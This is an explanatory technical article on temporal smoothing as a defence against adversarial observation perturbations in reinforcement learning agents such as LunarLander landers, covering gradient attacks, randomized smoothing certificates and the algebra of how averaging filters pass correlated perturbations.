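# Temporal smoothing of observations as a defence against adversarial perturbations in reinforcement learning

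## How an attacker misleads an agent through its observations

A reinforcement learning agent learns its task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards, and acts on a stream of measurements. An attacker can try to make it act badly by adding adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed for that purpose, to those measurements. Temporal smoothing defends against this with a filter that replaces the newest measurement with an average of the last few before the agent acts on it. This greatly weakens a brief perturbation, but it adds delay, because the average lags behind the present.

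### The landing task

LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, is a standard task in Gymnasium, a library of test tasks. The simulator is the *environment*, and the program that flies the craft is the *agent*. At every time step the environment is in some *state*, and the agent receives an *observation* of that state and returns an *action*. Gymnasium's official description, *Lunar Lander*, lists eight numbers in the observation: two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt angle, the rate of turning, and one number for each leg, which is 1 if the leg touches the ground and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing.

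Each action earns the agent a *reward*, which rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and straightens up. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3. At the end of the episode, a safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and a return of 200 counts as solving the task. The agent's learned *policy*, written π, is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns an observation into an action.

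In many tasks, the observation shows only part of the state, as a camera image does. In LunarLander, the observation's eight numbers describe nearly the whole state, so unless someone tampers with them, older observations add little information to the newest one.

### How DQN, PPO and SAC choose actions

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), the benchmark that supplies most of the direct evidence on smoothing, tested agents trained with three learning algorithms. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which applied it to Atari games with only raw pixels as input. For each available action the network estimates a Q-value, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays optimally afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

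*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the policy directly. The policy network outputs a probability for each action or, when the action is a continuous quantity, the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws it. The training objective removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update, hence the name. For continuous control, *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trains a policy to collect reward while keeping its actions as random as it can. At test time, the agent usually takes the mean action instead of a random draw, as OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* guide explains.

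According to *RL Algorithms*, the compatibility table for the Stable Baselines3 code library, which Mohan and colleagues used, DQN handles only discrete actions (pick one of four), soft actor-critic (SAC) handles only continuous ones (set two throttles), and PPO can handle either. The type of action affects how an agent responds to an attack. Suppose a DQN rates "main engine" at 10.2 and "do nothing" at 10.1. A small change to the observation affects the action only if it lifts the second value above the first, in which case the craft loses all its thrust for that step. By contrast, a continuous policy's throttle settings shift with every change to the observation, usually by a correspondingly small amount.

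This contrast is somewhat weaker in LunarLander. In the continuous version, the main engine is off for commands below 0 and jumps to half power at 0, and the side boosters do not fire for commands between −0.5 and 0.5. A SAC policy whose commands are near one of these thresholds can therefore switch between off and on, much as a DQN does.

### The true state and the false observation

An observation attack changes only the numbers that reach the policy and does not itself move the spacecraft. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this threat as the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The paper gives the example of a car that steers by GPS. An error in the reported position does not move the car, but a manoeuvre based on the wrong position can crash it into a wall.

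An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight. Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may present when the true state is s, and a function ν with which the attacker picks one. Each step then runs as follows:

ν(s) ∈ B(s),  a ~ π(· | ν(s)),  s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

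The policy draws its action a from the false observation ν(s), while the next state s′ follows from the true state s. A perturbation can therefore do harm only by changing the agent's action. The harm can still be large, because each bad action leaves the agent in a worse position for the next one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding along the trajectory as the main difference from attacks on ordinary classifiers.

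In an example from Zhang and colleagues with three states and two actions, the attacker shows the agent state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy that is optimal without an attacker then always picks an action that earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward.

They also prove that the largest loss of value in any state is at most α times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|. With a typical γ of 0.99, the bracketed term is about 9,900, so the bound is far too loose to predict a score. But it does show that designers should aim for a policy whose actions barely change when the input does.

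The analysis assumes an attacker without memory, which chooses each perturbation based only on the current state. It does not cover attackers that coordinate their perturbations over many steps. This limitation matters here because those attackers pose the greatest threat to a defence that averages observations over time.

### What a budget of ε allows

Without a limit, the attacker could show the policy observations from a different landing. B(s) therefore usually contains only observations within a distance ε of the true one. The limit ε is called the *perturbation budget* and applies separately at each time step. The perturbations it allows depend on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the size of its largest entry, max|δᵢ|, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every number by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), so an attacker with an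 ℓ2 budget who changes one number by the full ε cannot change any others.

The same ε allows a larger perturbation under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. With eight numbers and ε = 0.05, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all eight by 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.14. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads the budget evenly can shift each by only about 0.018. In early experiments on Atari games, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, multiplied the ℓ2 budget by √d, where d is the number of inputs, to compensate. Mohan and colleagues use ℓ∞ for discrete actions and ℓ2 for continuous ones. Unless their code rescales in the same way, a given ε allows a weaker attack on SAC than on DQN, and comparing the two directly at equal ε makes SAC look more robust than it is relative to DQN.

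The relative size of a perturbation also depends on the units of the entry it changes. In the current version of LunarLander, a shift of 0.05 covers 1 per cent of the range of a coordinate (−2.5 to 2.5) but only 0.25 per cent of the range of a velocity (−10 to 10). On a leg-contact entry, the same shift produces a value that an unperturbed sensor never would.

### FGSM, PGD and JSMA

A *white-box* attacker has a copy of the policy network and can use it to calculate which way to push each number in the observation. The attacker chooses a loss L to increase and computes its gradient as in training, but with respect to the input instead of the weights. Huang and colleagues treat the policy's preferred action as the right answer and use a loss that grows as the policy's probability of choosing that action falls. A DQN's choice stays the same under almost every tiny change of input, which makes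 the gradient zero nearly everywhere, so they convert the Q-values into smooth probabilities with a softmax when computing the attack.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers, takes a single step:

õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L(π, o))

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every number in the observation by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker uses the gradient itself as the perturbation, scaled to length ε.

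Suppose a simplified lander observes only its height h and vertical velocity v, and fires its main engine when the score g = −2h − 3v is positive. Low altitude and fast descent both raise the score. At h = 0.40 and v = −0.30, the score is −0.80 + 0.90 = 0.10, so the engine fires. The usual loss for the answer "fire" is L = log(1 + e^(−g)), and its gradient here is (0.95, 1.43). Both entries are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.05 adds 0.05 to both observations. The policy receives (0.45, −0.25), the score becomes −0.90 + 0.75 = −0.15, and the engine stays off. The lander is actually still at height 0.40 and descending at 0.30, but it is no longer braking.

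Random errors of the same size are much less dangerous, because only one of the four ways to raise or lower each of these two numbers by 0.05 flips the decision. An ℓ2 step of length 0.05 also flips it, but more narrowly, with a score of −0.08.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such steps are strong because many small changes add up. In a linear model, the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. By that argument, an attacker can have a far larger effect by perturbing an image with thousands of pixels than by perturbing eight flight readings.

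Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at the starting point can be wrong a little further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

oₖ₊₁ = Π(oₖ + α · sign(∇ₒ L(π, oₖ)))

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the budget if it falls outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points per example and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. Both the finding and the conjecture concern the loss on one input, but an attacker of an agent cares about the return over a whole episode.

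Implementation details can also weaken PGD. Mohan and colleagues use ten steps of ε/10 by default. A run that starts from the true observation then changes a given number in it by the full ε only if the gradient for that number keeps the same sign through all ten steps. FGSM makes the full change in one step, so the simpler attack may well be stronger on a bumpy loss surface.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters a few numbers and leaves the rest alone. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) builds it on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ of every network output Fⱼ with respect to every input xᵢ. To push the network towards a target output t by increasing inputs, the attacker gives each input a score:

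S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

The score is zero if raising the input would lower the target output or raise the others overall. The attacker changes the input with the highest score, recomputes the table, and repeats until the target output is the highest or the distortion reaches its limit. Changing one input can be enough. A small network that had learned the logical AND gave 0.11 for the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43). In the stripped-down lander, adding 0.05 to the velocity alone brings the score to −0.05 and shuts off the engine. The version in *RoAd-RL* perturbs the two most influential inputs at each step.

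The three attacks require very different amounts of computation. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, report that FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, PGD needs tens to hundreds, and JSMA needs hundreds to thousands of forward passes and several times as many backward ones. An attacker who must deliver a perturbation within each control step therefore has good reason to prefer FGSM.

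### Attacks from 2017 to 2026

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack trained reinforcement learning policies at test time. On four Atari games, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 (an ℓ∞ bound) often cut the score by half or more. Storing the image in ordinary 8-bit form would erase a change that small. Perturbations computed on one policy also worked, though less strongly, on another policy for the same game, so an attacker could target a policy without having a copy of it.

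FGSM and PGD are still routinely used in 2026, alongside newer attacks that are stronger and more specialised. Schott and colleagues describe a 2025 variant of PGD for continuous actions that pushes the policy's whole action distribution away from the one it produces on clean observations, instead of targeting a single action. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to produce perturbations correlated over time, and reports an improvement of about 3 per cent over earlier attacks that also aim at long-run reward. The trained network needs one forward pass per perturbation.

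Attackers also need less access than they used to. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker learns from recordings of the task being done safely, without querying the victim or inspecting its network. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the search for attacks on agents that use a learned model of their environment. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies bounded perturbations to some of the agents in a team.

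The threat model has changed much less than the attacks. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still lets the attacker show the agent any observation within ε of the true state in the ℓ∞ norm, while the environment still transitions from the true state. This definition excludes attacks that change the meaning of an observation and leave the ε-ball, including some that use diffusion models.

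### Retraining the policy or filtering its input

A defender can train a policy to withstand perturbations, which is called robust training, or keep the existing policy and clean up the observations it receives. Mądry and colleagues formulate robust training for classifiers as a min-max problem, in which an inner search finds the worst perturbation within the budget and an outer search adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. This approach has proved difficult to apply to agents. Zhang and colleagues cite an early attempt on the Atari game Pong that raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5, where +21 is optimal. Their own method instead penalises the policy during training for changing its action probabilities within B(s). According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, overly aggressive training attacks can make the task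 unsolvable, while overly weak ones produce little robustness.

An *inference-time defence* leaves the trained policy unchanged and processes each observation before the policy receives it. In the pipeline of Mohan and colleagues, each observation passes through the attack, then temporal smoothing (the defence), then the policy. Such a defence takes little effort to add and works for a policy that is impractical to retrain. But the policy learned from unfiltered observations, so a filter that alters them may itself harm performance. The pipeline also favours the defender, because the attack module has access to the policy but not to the defence. FGSM therefore computes its gradient as though the perturbed observation went straight into the network. An *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the filter, would take the averaging into account.

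## How temporal smoothing works and how it differs from similar defences

Temporal smoothing averages observations over time and takes only a few lines of code. Its name is confusing because researchers also use "smoothing" for several defences that do not average over time. One of these, randomized smoothing, has a mathematical guarantee that temporal smoothing lacks.

### The moving average, the exponential average and the median

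Let õₜ be the observation that reaches the filter at step t, including any perturbation. The *moving average* is the mean of the last w observations, where w is the *window*:

xₜ = (1/w) · (õₜ + õₜ₋₁ + …), with w terms in the sum

The policy receives xₜ instead of õₜ. The *exponential average* has no window. It keeps one running value and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

xₜ = α · õₜ + (1 − α) · xₜ₋₁

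The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α smooths more. An observation from k steps ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows but never reaches zero.

The *per-feature median* replaces each number in the observation with the median of its last w values. Because it handles each number separately, the policy can receive, for example, a height from one time step and a velocity from another, a combination that may never have occurred.

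The RoAd-RL library of Mohan and colleagues includes the moving average and the median but not the exponential average. Their benchmark uses w = 3 for the moving average and w = 5 for the median.

In pseudocode, with one of the three middle lines active:

```
at the start of an episode:
    buffer ← w copies of the first observation
    m      ← the first observation

at every step, given observation o:
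    add o to buffer and drop the oldest entry
    moving average:       x ← sum(buffer) / w
    median:               x[j] ← middle value of feature j in buffer, for each j
    exponential average:  m ← α·o + (1 − α)·m ;  x ← m
    action ← policy(x)
```

The filter needs values to fill its buffer at the start of each episode. Gymnasium's frame-stacking tool, which must also fill a buffer, repeats the first observation by default but accepts zeros or a custom value. Zeros would suit an average badly because, with w = 3, a lander that starts at height 1.4 would appear to be at 0.47. If the first observation is repeated instead, a perturbation of it fills the whole window and reaches the policy at full strength on the first step, two thirds on the second and one third on the third. The filter must also empty its buffer between episodes, or the first averages of a new landing will include observations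 from the end of the previous one.

In the following example, a lander descends by 0.02 per step, and at step 4 the height reading is 0.30 too high. The moving average and the median both use a window of 3, and α is 0.5, so each filter lags a steady descent by about one step.

| Step | True height | Observed | Moving average | Exponential average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
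| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.493 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.44 | **0.74** | 0.560 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.540 | 0.514 | 0.460 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.457 | 0.420 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.400 |

The spike raises the moving average by 0.10, a third of the spike's size, for three steps. It raises the exponential average by 0.15 at first, and the effect then halves at every step. The median rises by only 0.02, for two steps. A median over w readings (with w odd) can tolerate up to (w − 1)/2 wrong values, however large the errors. This advantage depends on the bad readings being a minority, but in the benchmark the attacker perturbs every observation.

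### What the filter needs from the policy

In RoAd-RL, the filter sits between the attack and the policy. A defence receives the observation and a short record with the budget, the step and the random seed, but not the policy. Mohan and colleagues chose this design so that any defence would work with any attack and any policy. A moving average therefore needs no retraining or gradients, and it can be used without knowing whether DQN, PPO or SAC produced the network. For LunarLander with a window of w = 3, it has to store 24 numbers.

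The drawback of this position in the pipeline is that the filter never has access to a clean observation, so its buffer holds perturbed ones from the first step of an attack onwards. Each perturbation also stays in the window for w steps and affects the policy's input at each one.

### Frame stacking

Frame stacking also keeps a buffer of recent observations, but it passes the whole buffer to the policy instead of an average. With three LunarLander observations, the policy receives 24 numbers rather than eight. A network built for eight inputs can't accept 24, so designers must choose stacking before training. But stacking lets the network compare successive frames and detect, for example, which way a ball is moving, which is information that averaging blurs.

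A network could learn to average its stacked frames, but ordinary training does not specifically encourage this. Stacking alone has not stopped attacks. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) used small perturbations to mislead Atari agents that all received the last four frames.

### Smooth policies, smooth actions and averages of a single observation

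Zhang and colleagues use a training penalty to make a policy "smooth", meaning that similar observations should lead to similar actions. This kind of smoothness does not involve time. The penalty could be combined with temporal smoothing, since a filter shrinks the perturbation and a smooth policy responds less to what remains.

Other defences filter the actions after the policy has chosen them. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) does this for robot policies that predict several actions ahead, so that each time step has several predicted actions. In one manipulation task under attack, taking the median of these predictions instead of the mean raised the success rate from 0.335 to 0.675.

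Some filters average or take medians within a single time step. One is "spatial smoothing", which He and colleagues tested their attack against. It is a median filter that blurs each input image without using earlier ones. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) averaged three corrected copies of each observation in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*. One copy had random noise added, one had passed through an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct clean observations), and one kept only the main directions of variation in the data. In a highway simulation, FGSM cut a DQN agent's mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and the averaged copy brought it back to 18.38. With any one correction alone, the mean reward was only about 7. None of the gain came from averaging over time. The defence needs no retraining of the policy and is a forerunner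 of the ones in RoAd-RL.

### Randomized smoothing and the reward certificate

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input. In the usual version, as Schott and colleagues describe it, the agent processes many noisy copies of one observation and combines the resulting actions. The Gaussian-noise defence in RoAd-RL is also called "randomized smoothing", although it adds noise with a standard deviation σ of only 0.01 and does no averaging.

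Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved what noise can guarantee for an agent. Their *policy smoothing* adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, measured as the ℓ2 length of all the perturbations together:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

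The attacker can spend it evenly or save it for critical moments. Let p be the probability that the noisy agent reaches some reward threshold when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, the probability of reaching that threshold is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the noisy agent lands safely in 90 per cent of unattacked episodes. With B = σ, the formula guarantees 61 per cent under attack, and with B = 2σ only 24 per cent. Applying the bound at every possible threshold gives a lower limit on the average return.

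Similar guarantees already existed for image classifiers, but they assume that the attack only shifts the bell curve of noisy inputs. When the target is an agent, the attacker can observe how it reacted to earlier noise and adapt the next perturbation, so the perturbed inputs no longer follow a shifted bell curve. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting in this way does not weaken the bound. In the worst case over all environments and policies, the attacker uses the entire budget to change one number in the first observation. The problem then reduces to two bell curves with standard deviation σ whose centres lie B apart, and the formula follows from their overlap.

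A time average alone gives no such guarantee. With random noise, an input that the policy receives under attack could also have arisen without an attack, so the agent's record in unattacked episodes limits how badly it can do under attack. A moving average is deterministic. If the attacker adds the same offset δ to every observation, the average shifts by exactly δ once the window is full. The policy may switch off the engine at that shifted input, and clean episodes may never reveal this, however many are run. To guarantee anything, the designer would also need to know, for example, how sharply the network's output can change and how much a wrong action can reduce the reward.

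A designer could combine the two defences by adding the noise first and averaging afterwards. The certificate would still hold, because the theorem allows the agent any kind of memory, but the guarantee would come entirely from the noise.

The certificates were useful in short tasks but not in a full game of Pong. Kumar and colleagues trained agents with noise and estimated p from 10,000 episodes. On Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a one-round version of Pong, the guaranteed average return was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under attack.

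The guarantee is also hard to apply to benchmarks with a budget per step, because its own budget covers the whole episode. An attacker who may use an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 at each of 400 steps has B = 0.05 · √400 = 1. With the σ of 0.01 in RoAd-RL, B/σ is 100 and the guarantee is worthless. Bringing the ratio down to 1 would take noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would drown out most of a lander's height reading. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the same noise and the same kind of budget, and tries to maximise the perturbation that the certificate covers.

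### How S-DQN and S-PPO recovered the clean return

Noise strong enough to support a useful certificate can severely degrade the performance of an agent that wasn't trained with it. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) measured this on three Atari games, with scores scaled so that an ordinary DQN gets 1.000 without noise or attack. Adding noise at test time reduced the DQN's score without an attack to 0.424. A PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 reduced the score to zero with or without the noise.

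S-DQN puts a *denoiser*, a second network, in front of the existing Q-network. During training, the Q-network's weights stay fixed while the denoiser learns to reconstruct the clean observation from a noisy one and to keep the resulting Q-values consistent with the rewards. At test time, the agent makes many noisy copies of the current observation, denoises each one, and takes the action that most often has the highest Q-value.

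Counting also gives a cleaner guarantee for individual decisions. If the leading action comes out on top in a share q₁ of the copies and the runner-up in a share q₂, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the agent's choice. For σ = 0.1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.128. An earlier method averaged the raw Q-values, and its guarantee depended on the range those values could take. In an example from Sun and colleagues, widening the range from ±3.5 to ±10 shrinks the guaranteed radius from 0.086 to 0.007.

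With the denoiser, the clean score rose to 0.989, and the score under PGD was 0.818 at ε = 0.01 and 0.377 at ε = 0.05. Starting from a robustly trained Q-network gave scores of 0.929 on clean observations and 0.735 at ε = 0.05.

PPO tolerates noise better, so S-PPO has no denoiser and trains the policy with the noise present. The agent computes an action for each noisy copy of the current observation and takes the median of each action component, which is again not a median over time. On two simulated walking and hopping tasks, S-PPO scored 0.929 without an attack. Ordinary PPO scored 0.870, or 0.783 with noise added only at test time. Under the most damaging of four attacks, however, basic S-PPO fell to 0.226, against 0.132 for ordinary PPO. Combining S-PPO with a robust training method raised its score under that attack to 0.604.

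Sun and colleagues also found that the standard attack made smoothed agents look safer than they were. Ordinary PGD, which computes its gradient without the noise, reduced S-DQN's reward by 23.6 per cent on average. An adapted version that included the noise and the denoiser in the gradient calculation reduced it by 61.8 per cent. In the game Freeway, the score fell from 34.0 to 32.0 under the ordinary attack and to 6.6 under the adapted one. RoAd-RL's attacks also ignore the defence, so its scores for temporal smoothing may be too favourable.

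### Where the defence came from

Mohan and colleagues cite *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* for temporal smoothing, apparently by mistake. In that paper, Lin and colleagues present two attacks and propose no defence. They write that they know of no earlier work on defending deep reinforcement learning agents.

The citation may be a mix-up with another 2017 paper by the same first author. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) do use past observations for defence, and believe they were the first to do so for neural network policies. Their system predicts the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's actions, then runs the policy on both the predicted and the observed frame. If the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the system treats the observed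 frame as attacked and uses the predicted frame to choose the action.

Unlike an average, a good prediction accounts for the latest movement, so it need not lag behind. However, the system needs access to the policy's outputs and a prediction model trained on a million frames per game. Schott and colleagues' survey of robust reinforcement learning does not list time averaging among its families of defences. Its closest entry is recurrent networks, which learn what to retain from earlier observations. The moving average is a standard signal-processing tool, and probably no single paper introduced it to this field.

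*Tactics* does matter for temporal smoothing, but as a source of attacks. Huang and colleagues had perturbed every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues observed that in Pong a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle, and they looked for a way to attack only when it counts. Their *strategically-timed attack* measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

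For a DQN, π(a | s) is the softmax of the Q-values. The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a threshold β, searching for a small perturbation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest probability under π. A higher β means fewer attacks. Across five Atari games, perturbing about 25 per cent of the steps did as much damage on average as perturbing all of them.

The paper's other attack, the *enchanting attack*, steers the agent towards a state the attacker chooses. The attacker uses a video-prediction model and a planner to find a sequence of actions that leads there. It then perturbs each observation to induce the next action, replanning after every step. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time for targets up to 40 steps ahead.

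The timed attack perturbs only one step in four, but it chooses those steps by how much is at stake. In Pong, the critical steps probably come in a row, as the ball nears the paddle, and three attacked steps in a row would fill the window of a three-step moving average. If the attacked steps were evenly spaced, the window would never contain more than one of them.

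## Which perturbations an average over time removes

A moving average removes most of a perturbation that keeps changing sign but none of a constant one. Most attacks fall between these extremes, and simple algebra gives the fraction of each that reaches the policy.

### Splitting the average into signal and attack

Write the observation that reaches the filter as õₜ = oₜ + δₜ, where oₜ is the true observation and δₜ is the attacker's perturbation. The moving average is linear, so the average of these sums is the sum of two averages:

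xₜ = (mean of the last w true observations) + (mean of the last w perturbations)

Without an attack, the policy would receive the mean of the true observations. This mean lags behind the true state, which is a drawback of the defence. An attack adds only the mean of the perturbations, δ̄ₜ, to the policy's input, and δ̄ₜ depends only on the perturbations and the window.

The attack can still affect the true observations indirectly, because a wrong action changes where the craft goes next. The split holds along the path the episode takes, even if that path differs from the one it would have taken without the attack. It would fail if the software clipped each perturbed observation to a fixed range before averaging, because clipping is not linear. The exponential average splits in the same way as the moving average, but the median does not.

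Whether a given δ̄ₜ changes the action depends on the policy. In the earlier simplified-lander example, a perturbation of 0.05 in both readings lowered the score from 0.10 to −0.15 and shut the engine off. If averaging cuts the perturbation to a third, the score falls by 0.083 to 0.017, which is still positive, so the engine keeps firing.

### Four perturbations and a window of three

The table follows one number in the observation, with w = 3 and a window that held only clean readings before the attack began.

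| Perturbation, step by step | Shift at the policy's input |
|---|---|
| Isolated: ε, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | ε/3, ε/3, ε/3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Alternating: ε, −ε, ε, −ε, ε, −ε | ε/3, 0, ε/3, −ε/3, ε/3, −ε/3 |
| Constant: ε, ε, ε, ε, ε, ε | ε/3, 2ε/3, ε, ε, ε, ε |
| Independent noise, standard deviation σ | noise, standard deviation 0.58σ once the window is full |

Averaging shrinks the isolated perturbation to a third of its size but makes it last three times as long, so the shifts still add up to ε. A policy with a threshold benefits from this. In the simplified lander, the unfiltered perturbation flips any "fire" decision with a score below 0.25, for one step. The filtered one flips only those with a score below 0.083, but over three steps. A continuous policy that responds in proportion to its input benefits less, because its throttle error is a third as large but lasts three times as long.

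If a perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε at successive time steps, averaging over a window of w steps removes it completely when w is even. When w is odd, one term is left uncancelled, so a perturbation of size ε/w remains.

The variances of independent noise add, so the sum of three perturbations, each with variance σ², has variance 3σ². Dividing the sum by 3 divides its variance by 9, which leaves σ²/3, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of √3. *Moving Average Filters*, in The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, gives the general rule that noise falls by the square root of the number of points averaged, so averaging 100 points reduces it tenfold. According to the guide, no other linear filter removes more random noise while keeping sudden changes in the signal equally sharp. All the readings are equally noisy, so there is no reason to give any of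 them extra weight.

Even so, some of the noise gets through at full size. If each perturbation is independently +ε or −ε with equal probability, all three in the window have the same sign a quarter of the time, and the average is then ±ε. The remaining noise is also more persistent than the original noise. *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) gives the correlation between moving-average outputs k steps apart as 1 − k/w, where w is the window length. With w = 3, neighbouring outputs have a correlation of 2/3 because they share two of their three readings.

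The constant perturbation reaches full strength on the third step and stays there. A longer window would only postpone this.

### Perturbations that resemble their predecessors

Independent noise is a poor model of an attacker, as Kumar and colleagues point out, because an attacker can adapt each perturbation to the agent's earlier reactions. Even an attacker who doesn't plan ahead can produce correlated perturbations. In the simplified lander, FGSM adds ε to both numbers whenever the engine should fire and subtracts ε from both whenever it should stay off, so the perturbation changes only when the policy's preferred action changes. If the craft needs to brake for ten steps, the attacker applies a constant perturbation for all ten, and a three-step average gives partial protection on the first two steps and none from the third onwards.

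In a real network the gradient varies from one observation to the next, so its signs will not agree as perfectly. How quickly perturbations change also depends on the method of attack. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that have a recurrent memory, because such memory dilutes isolated, fast-changing perturbations. It compares six methods on a simulated walking task, with perturbations limited to 24 brightness levels per pixel. The perturbation's mean change from one frame to the next ranged from zero, for a fixed pattern, to about 20, apparently also in brightness levels.

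To see how partial correlation affects the average, suppose that each perturbation has mean zero and variance σ², and that the correlation between two perturbations k steps apart is ρₖ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the entries in the table of covariances. For w = 3, that table is σ² times

| | δₜ | δₜ₋₁ | δₜ₋₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δₜ** | 1 | ρ₁ | ρ₂ |
| **δₜ₋₁** | ρ₁ | 1 | ρ₁ |
| **δₜ₋₂** | ρ₂ | ρ₁ | 1 |

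and its entries add up to 3 + 4ρ₁ + 2ρ₂. In general there are w ones on the diagonal, and ρₖ appears 2(w − k) times. Dividing the sum of perturbations by w divides its variance by w², so

Var(δ̄ₜ) = (σ²/w²) · [w + 2 Σ (w − k)ρₖ] = (σ²/w) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/w)ρₖ]

where k runs from 1 to w − 1. With ρ₁ = 0.8 and ρ₂ = 0.64, the bracket for w = 3 is

1 + 2 · (2/3 · 0.8 + 1/3 · 0.64) = 2.49

The averaged perturbation has a variance of 0.83σ² and a standard deviation of 0.91σ. Averaging therefore reduces the perturbation's typical size by 9 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for independent noise.

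Zięba expresses the same result as an *effective number of observations*, which is w divided by the bracket. Here it is 1.2, so the three perturbations average out about as well as 1.2 independent ones would. The number is 1 when the perturbations are identical, and it can exceed w if some correlations are negative. For the alternating perturbation, ρ₁ = −1 and ρ₂ = 1, which gives an effective number of 9 and a standard deviation of σ/3, as in the table of four cases.

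Widening the window reduces the standard deviation only slowly. If the correlation keeps falling by a fifth with every step, the standard deviation is 0.85σ for w = 5 and 0.74σ for w = 10. Matching the reduction that three observations would give against independent noise takes 22 observations, with a delay of more than ten steps. Running the control loop faster does not solve this. If the correlation decays in real time, as exp(−τ/T₀) for perturbations a time τ apart, the perturbations in more frequent readings are more strongly correlated. Zięba shows that for a window lasting a time T, much longer than T₀, the effective number levels off at T/(2T₀) however many readings the window contains.

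The formula covers only the part of the perturbation that varies around zero. If the perturbations have a nonzero mean μ, the filter leaves that mean unchanged, and the mean square of the perturbation that reaches the policy is μ² plus the variance above.

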